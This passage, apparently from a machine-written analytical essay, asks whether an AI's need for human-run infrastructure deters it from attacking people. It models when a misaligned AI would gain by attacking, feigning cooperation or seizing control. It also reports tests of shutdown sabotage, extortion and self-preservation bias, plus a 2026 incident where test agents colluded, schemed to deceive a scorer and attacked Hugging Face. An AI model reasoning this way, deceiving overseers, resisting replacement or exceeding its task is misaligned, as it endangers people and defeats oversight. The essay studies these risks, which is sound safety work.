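The harder it would be to survive without people, the more danger the AI will tolerate before attacking. But the longer it needs them, the less it can expect to survive the wait. An AI that believed Lee's estimate of fifty years would have little hope of staying hidden that long, even if people had only a small chance of catching it in any one year. Byrnes's view that an AI could rebuild from salvage belongs in the bottom row, where even a modest threat from people makes an early attack worthwhile.

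The better choice also changes over time. At a yearly danger of 30%, the AI in the first example would do better to attack with ten years left. If it waited anyway and survived four years, waiting would become the better option because only six years would remain. But companies would have installed more robots by then. If these raised its chance of surviving alone from 10% to 15%, attacking would be better again.

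The model assumes the AI faces the same danger every year, which leaves out the most worrying case. If people announced that they would delete the AI next month, waiting would be worth almost nothing to it, so attacking would be better even with a 1% chance of surviving alone.

People can make themselves safer by getting better at catching misaligned AI. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes the risk of losing control of AI as increasingly plausible and still unaddressed. Better preparation would raise h, but it should also lower p, since people who can respond quickly are harder to defeat. Suppose it raised h from 10% to 20% and cut p from 80% to 20%. The AI's chance of success would fall from 8% to 2% if it attacked now, and from 31% to 10% if it waited. It would still prefer to wait, and people would be safer whichever it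 chose.

#### Permanent cooperation

The AI might also have the option of never attacking. Suppose people offered to keep it running and give it a fifth of what it wanted, and it thought there was a 90% chance they would keep their word. The offer would be worth 0.18 to the AI, more than twice the 0.08 it could expect from attacking now.

However, an AI facing a yearly danger of 5% could expect 0.54 from waiting. It would do best to accept the offer, cooperate for ten years and then break its promise. With these numbers, permanent cooperation is the best choice only if the yearly danger is above about 15%. A deal is therefore better at preventing an attack by an AI in high danger than a delayed attack by an AI in less danger.

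The value of a deal also depends on the AI's goals. An AI with modest wants might be almost satisfied with a small share of the world's resources, but one that wanted to turn as many galaxies as possible into paperclips would consider the same share only a small success. Either AI would have to trust people to keep the deal after they learned that the AI was misaligned.

#### Taking control without killing everyone

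The 10% chance of survival applies to an AI that has lost its human workers. If the AI took control and kept them working, its hardware would be much safer. Suppose the takeover had a 50% chance of working, because people would be alive to resist, and the AI then had a 90% chance of surviving. Its overall chance of success would be 45%, and it would do better to act now if the yearly danger was above about 7%, compared with 21% for an attack that killed everyone.

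An AI's dependence on people therefore discourages mass killing much more than it discourages a takeover. In August 2026 Cotra wrote that within six months AI systems would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks they could plausibly go on to control the company and its future models, and eventually seize power from governments that had come to rely on AI. People would keep supplying chips and electricity during such a takeover.

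### Would a cautious AI leave people alone?

apxhard would say that this model makes the AI far too bold, because a dead AI makes no paperclips and the AI couldn't test a conflict with humanity in advance. People's unpredictability is therefore a reason not to provoke them. If the AI can't find a reliable way to keep people happy, apxhard argues, it has no reason to think it would find it easier to win a conflict with them.

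The last step doesn't follow, because an AI might be able to defeat people without knowing how to satisfy them, just as a farmer may be able to destroy a wasp nest without knowing how to keep the wasps content.

The rest of the argument amounts to saying that s is very small. If s is one in a thousand and the other values are unchanged, the AI should still attack when it faces a yearly danger above about 50%. An extremely cautious AI would tolerate a lot of danger, but if it put survival first, it would still act when people were preparing to delete it.

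An AI could reduce the danger in other ways, though, such as making itself useful, avoiding suspicion and helping people prevent wars that might damage the chip industry. apxhard expects a cautious AI to do this, and this is the most convincing part of the case. But people would struggle to tell whether a well-behaved AI had settled for cooperation or was waiting to attack. A cautious AI like the one Neyer describes would also want to depend less on any one supplier, including humanity, so it would have reason to encourage automation.

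### Impatient, mistaken and competing AIs

So far we have assumed that the AI is patient, well informed, and threatened only by people. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the AI is in some cases more likely to attack people while it still needs them.

#### Goals with a deadline

Suppose an AI values success 20% less for every year it has to wait. With a yearly danger of 5%, waiting ten years is worth about 0.06 to it, less than the 0.08 it expects from attacking now. A patient AI in the same position would wait. But if rebuilding after an attack also took many years, the impatient AI would have to discount the value of a successful attack too.

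An AI might care about nothing beyond its current task. Heninger makes the good point in his AI Impacts post that such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone. An AI that only wants to finish a report by Friday gains nothing by conquering the world. But its lack of motive is then what protects people, since its dependence on them matters little when its servers only have to last until Friday. If a harmful action would help with the report, the prospect of chips failing in ten years gives it no reason to hold back.

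#### An AI that doesn't mind dying

The dependence argument already allows for an AI that only wants a successor to survive, but it doesn't apply to an AI whose final goal is to kill people. The chance of surviving afterwards, s, doesn't matter to such an AI, so it compares p directly with its chances if it waits. With the earlier numbers, it would attack as soon as the yearly danger was above about 1%. But it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone if it stopped working partway through the attack, so p should be far below 80% if success means extinction.

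#### Mistakes about dependence

An AI might also misjudge s, its chance of surviving alone. If s were really 1% but the AI believed it was 50%, it would attack once the yearly danger reached 8%, when it should have tolerated a danger of up to 38%. The attack would probably destroy the AI, but it would still harm people.

Neyer and apxhard describe what an intelligent AI ought to conclude, and a superintelligence probably would notice that it needed power stations. The greater worry is a system that is very good at attacking but much worse at judging how it would keep its machines running. This mix of abilities is plausible because people can test hacking on computers far more easily than they can test running a power grid without staff.

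#### Rivals

Competition makes waiting more dangerous. If five other AIs each had a 5% chance per year of taking over, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 23%. That risk alone is above the 21% at which the AI in the first example should attack.

Having more AIs also raises the chance that at least one makes a mistake. If ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of badly overestimating their prospects, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of any mistake would be lower, but if one copy was wrong, the others probably would be too.

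Rival AIs might also protect people. An AI that depended on human industry would lose its hardware if a reckless competitor killed everyone, so it would have a strong reason to warn people or help stop the attack. The dependence argument may therefore be stronger when there are several AIs than when there is only one, because every cautious system would have a reason to restrain the others. The argument would be much weaker if the rival planned to take over and keep the workers alive.

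### What have AI systems done so far?

Researchers have tested whether AI systems resist shutdown or replacement, and one large incident in 2026 left detailed records of the systems' reasoning. Nobody has yet seen an AI weigh an attack on humanity against its need for people to run power stations.

#### Tests

The results from 2025 are hard to interpret. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reviews several of them. In one set of experiments, models often sabotaged their own shutdown while doing simple maths tasks, but a later analysis found that unclear instructions could explain much of this. In another, models playing company assistants turned to extortion or leaked information. They behaved differently depending on whether they thought the situation was a test.

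Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by giving ten models ordinary computer work, such as dealing with a budget shortfall or finishing an analysis on a machine due for deletion. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with shutdown controls.

The models used a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used one. In the basic version of the tasks, the models took shortcuts in 4 of 210 runs when the approved procedure was open and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked it. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

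In another comparison, where the rules allowed the shortcut, the models used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the task. This is evidence that the models took shortcuts partly because the shortcuts were useful. A review of the 86 cases confirmed 83 as shortcuts aimed at the task, and in 78 of those the model linked the shortcut to its assignment. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users.

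They also ran a follow-up with the two Gemini models on three of the tasks. When the procedure was blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they also had an approved way to report that they were stuck, they took the shortcut in only 4 of 18, though a reminder of the policy worked just as well. The result fits the idea that an AI is less likely to break the rules if it has an acceptable alternative, but this test is very different from negotiating with a superintelligence.

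*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) reports stronger signs of self-preservation. The researchers asked 23 models whether to replace an old AI system with a new one that had better test scores on average. Each model judged every case twice, once playing the old system and once playing the new one. The researchers counted how often the model recommended keeping the old system when playing the old one, and switching to the new system when playing the new one.

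This happened in 3.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. When defending their place, biased models often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when they were in the replacement's role. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better. Letting a model reason for longer usually reduced the bias.

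Migliarini and colleagues show that many models take the side of the role they are given, but this isn't enough to show that the models want to survive. The test measured the models' advice, and the models had nothing to lose. A lawyer would also argue for whichever client hired them, without necessarily caring about that client. Still, a company that asked such a model whether to replace it could get biased advice.

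#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the days around the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

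The agents were taking a test of computer-security skills, and errors in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got those answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

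Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, mentions other motives in a summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), including finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. He adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents didn't protect themselves consistently either. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that might help the rest, and several crashed or ended their runs as a result. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their working budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose.

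This is a problem for the dependence argument, which assumes that an AI wants to survive. An agent willing to sacrifice its own run to improve other agents' scores may not care much whether its hardware will work in ten years. A group of agents could still care about its collective survival, but the motives Greenblatt describes are about scores and access.

The incident also counts against Neyer's expectation that copies of an AI would be a serious danger to one another. These agents had never met, but most soon shared discoveries and followed one another's instructions, although their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. METR found that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to the copy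 of the investigation on LessWrong.

Hundreds of capable agents attacked a real company because they shared a false belief about their own situation. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set up the check they feared, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. An AI that misjudged its dependence on people would be making a different mistake, but this case shows that skilled, cooperative agents can still take drastic action on a false belief.

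The investigation has limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand long records, and studied only the period OpenAI set. A commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms.

In both the incident and the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, AI systems were more likely to break rules when they couldn't succeed by following them. In the wait-or-attack model, an AI that is sure it will be retrained is in much the same position. But the systems observed were trying to complete tasks lasting hours or days, and the evidence doesn't show whether a system with plans for decades would behave the same way.

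### Could an AI destroy itself and still kill everyone?

An AI that didn't mind dying would be hard to deter, but its dependence on people might stop it from completing an attack. This is one implication of a 2025 RAND study led by Vermeer. His team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. They found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out its doing so with engineered diseases or changes to the climate.

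One of RAND's four requirements was that the AI could "survive and operate without human maintainers" (*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, The Sociable, 2025). Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. According to the RAND report, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" while the AI was still pursuing survivors in isolated places.

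If an AI attacked while it still needed people, it would therefore be more likely to kill billions than to kill everyone. Its dependence on people gives some protection against human extinction but very little to any particular person.

The protection is also incomplete because some kinds of damage could continue after the AI stopped working. RAND's general list of minimum capabilities includes survival without people, but the list for the climate scenario, as The Sociable reports it, does not. An AI that had already done enough harm wouldn't need to keep running. It would still need to prepare on a huge scale without anyone stopping it, and the RAND team found it unclear how AI would bring such a scenario about.

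The study also concludes that extinction would not be plausible in these scenarios unless someone intended it. An AI that wants paperclips is therefore unlikely to choose a suicidal extinction attack, because it would gain nothing from it. An AI built or instructed to kill people would be more dangerous in this respect. The conclusion doesn't cover an AI that already has its own industry and lets it grow until the Earth can no longer support people, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

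#### Criticism of the RAND study

In a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND considered only three methods of extinction, although nobody can predict what something much smarter than RAND's authors would do. Its main objection is that people seldom seize power by killing all their subjects. For example, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

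The example leaves out a lot, including that a German army had already invaded the Netherlands when the bombs fell. But it supports the point that an attacker can win control with relatively few deaths. The occupiers then used Dutch factories and sent hundreds of thousands of Dutch men to work in Germany. An AI that still needed human industry might want roughly the same thing.

A reader replied that the group had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. That is a fair defence of the study. RAND's requirement also still applies if humans lose control, since an AI that ruled the world would need to be able to run without people before it killed the last of them. But it could build the necessary industry openly, with human labour and nobody able to stop it. The group's criticism is therefore strongest against anyone who is reassured about the long run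 because killing everyone at once is difficult.

Vermeer himself doesn't treat the need for human maintainers as permanent. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) think someone could plausibly build a generally capable robot controlled by human-level AI in the near future. They warn that a single software update might then put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. People able to repair the damage from an attack might also be scarce, because robots would have taken over much of that work.

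Among other measures, Vermeer and colleagues recommend favouring specialised robots over general-purpose ones. This would make hijacked robots less dangerous and would also keep AI dependent on people for longer. In the wait-or-attack model, an AI would then have less reason to attack suddenly because it would be less likely to survive without people, but more reason because it would otherwise have to wait longer. A sudden attack would become less attractive overall only if the first effect was larger.
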